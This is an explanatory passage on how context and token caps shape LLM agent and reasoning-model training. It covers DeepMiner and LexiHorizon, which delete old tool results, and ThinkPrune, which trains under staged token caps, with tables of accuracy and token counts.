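With a 32,000-token context, most failures that seem to show a weak agent happen because the context fills up. The DeepMiner agent trained with a limit of 60 turns. Its accuracy on BrowseComp passed 30% at about 60 tool calls and reached 33.5% at 100, so it could still use turns beyond its training cap.

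The model must be trained on the same shortened contexts it will get in use, so DeepMiner splits each long run into several training sequences with the old results already deleted. It trains on each response only once and assigns every sequence the advantage computed for the whole run.

*LexiHorizon* also keeps only the five latest tool results. At test time, the agent trained this way averaged 54.9 tool calls and had a final context of about 19,000 tokens, compared with 29.5 calls and about 51,000 tokens for one trained with full results. Both agents earned a small bonus for each tool call in runs that got credit for their answer, but the bonus stopped growing after 30 calls, so it can't explain the calls beyond that.

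*LexiHorizon* also compares token caps of 64K and 128K during training. With the 64K cap, runs kept hitting the limit, and then their length and number of tool calls dropped sharply. The resulting agent gave a valid answer in only 66.97% of test runs, compared with 99.88% under the 128K cap, and its accuracy on the XBench search benchmark was 22.8% instead of 59.8%. Its reward also fell to nearly zero, whereas an agent that had adapted to the cap by finishing sooner should have earned more. The result was therefore closer to a breakdown of training than to an agent learning to stop early.

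Deleting results can lose evidence in the longest runs. *LexiHorizon* reports 55 runs in which a deleted result had contained evidence for the answer. In 44 of them, the agent had already written the evidence into its reasoning. The evidence was lost in the other 11, all of which were among the 32 runs with more than 40 tool calls. The method also does not change step caps or timeouts.

### Tightening the cap on purpose

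Developers can deliberately use a cap to shorten a model's reasoning. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took models that already reasoned at length and trained them further under a strict token cap. A response earned a reward of 1 if a correct answer appeared within the cap and 0 otherwise, with no separate penalty for length.

To preserve accuracy, the team lowered the cap in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. After each stage, it kept the checkpoint with the shortest answers, provided accuracy on older problems from AIME, the school maths competition, had fallen by no more than a tenth of its original value. In testing, every model could use up to 32,768 tokens.

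| Model | MATH-500 accuracy, before and after | AIME 2024 accuracy, before and after | Average tokens on AIME, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.9% → 83.2% | 29.4% → 27.1% | 15,484 → 5,631 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 88.5% → 86.9% | 40.3% → 36.5% | 9,463 → 5,301 |
| QwQ-32B | 95.1% → 93.8% | 78.8% → 72.5% | 13,822 → 7,631 |

The habit of writing less clearly outlasted the cap, since all three models wrote far less than before even with plenty of room. But they hadn't learned to stop at 2,000 tokens. They averaged about 2,000 on the easier MATH-500 problems and wrote several times that on AIME. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can still reason at length when a problem requires it.

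The accuracy figures suggest that training removed some text that was useful on hard problems. Every model lost more accuracy on AIME than on MATH-500, and the strongest model lost the most, 6.3 points. One likely reason is that a cap of 2,000 to 4,000 tokens stops most attempts at a problem that takes QwQ-32B nearly 14,000, so the model learns mainly from problems it can finish quickly.

Lowering the cap in stages did not consistently improve scores. DeepScaleR scored 36.5% on AIME after three stages and 33.3% when the cap went straight to 2,000 tokens, but the DeepSeek model scored about the same either way, and QwQ-32B did slightly worse with stages.

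Later work has tried to save tokens without losing accuracy, and BudgetThinker, which tells the model how much of its budget remains, maintained accuracy on AIME. But Zavidnyi's team also found that answers stay shorter after the cap is removed, so a developer who tightens a cap to save tokens on easy problems can expect shorter answers to hard ones too.
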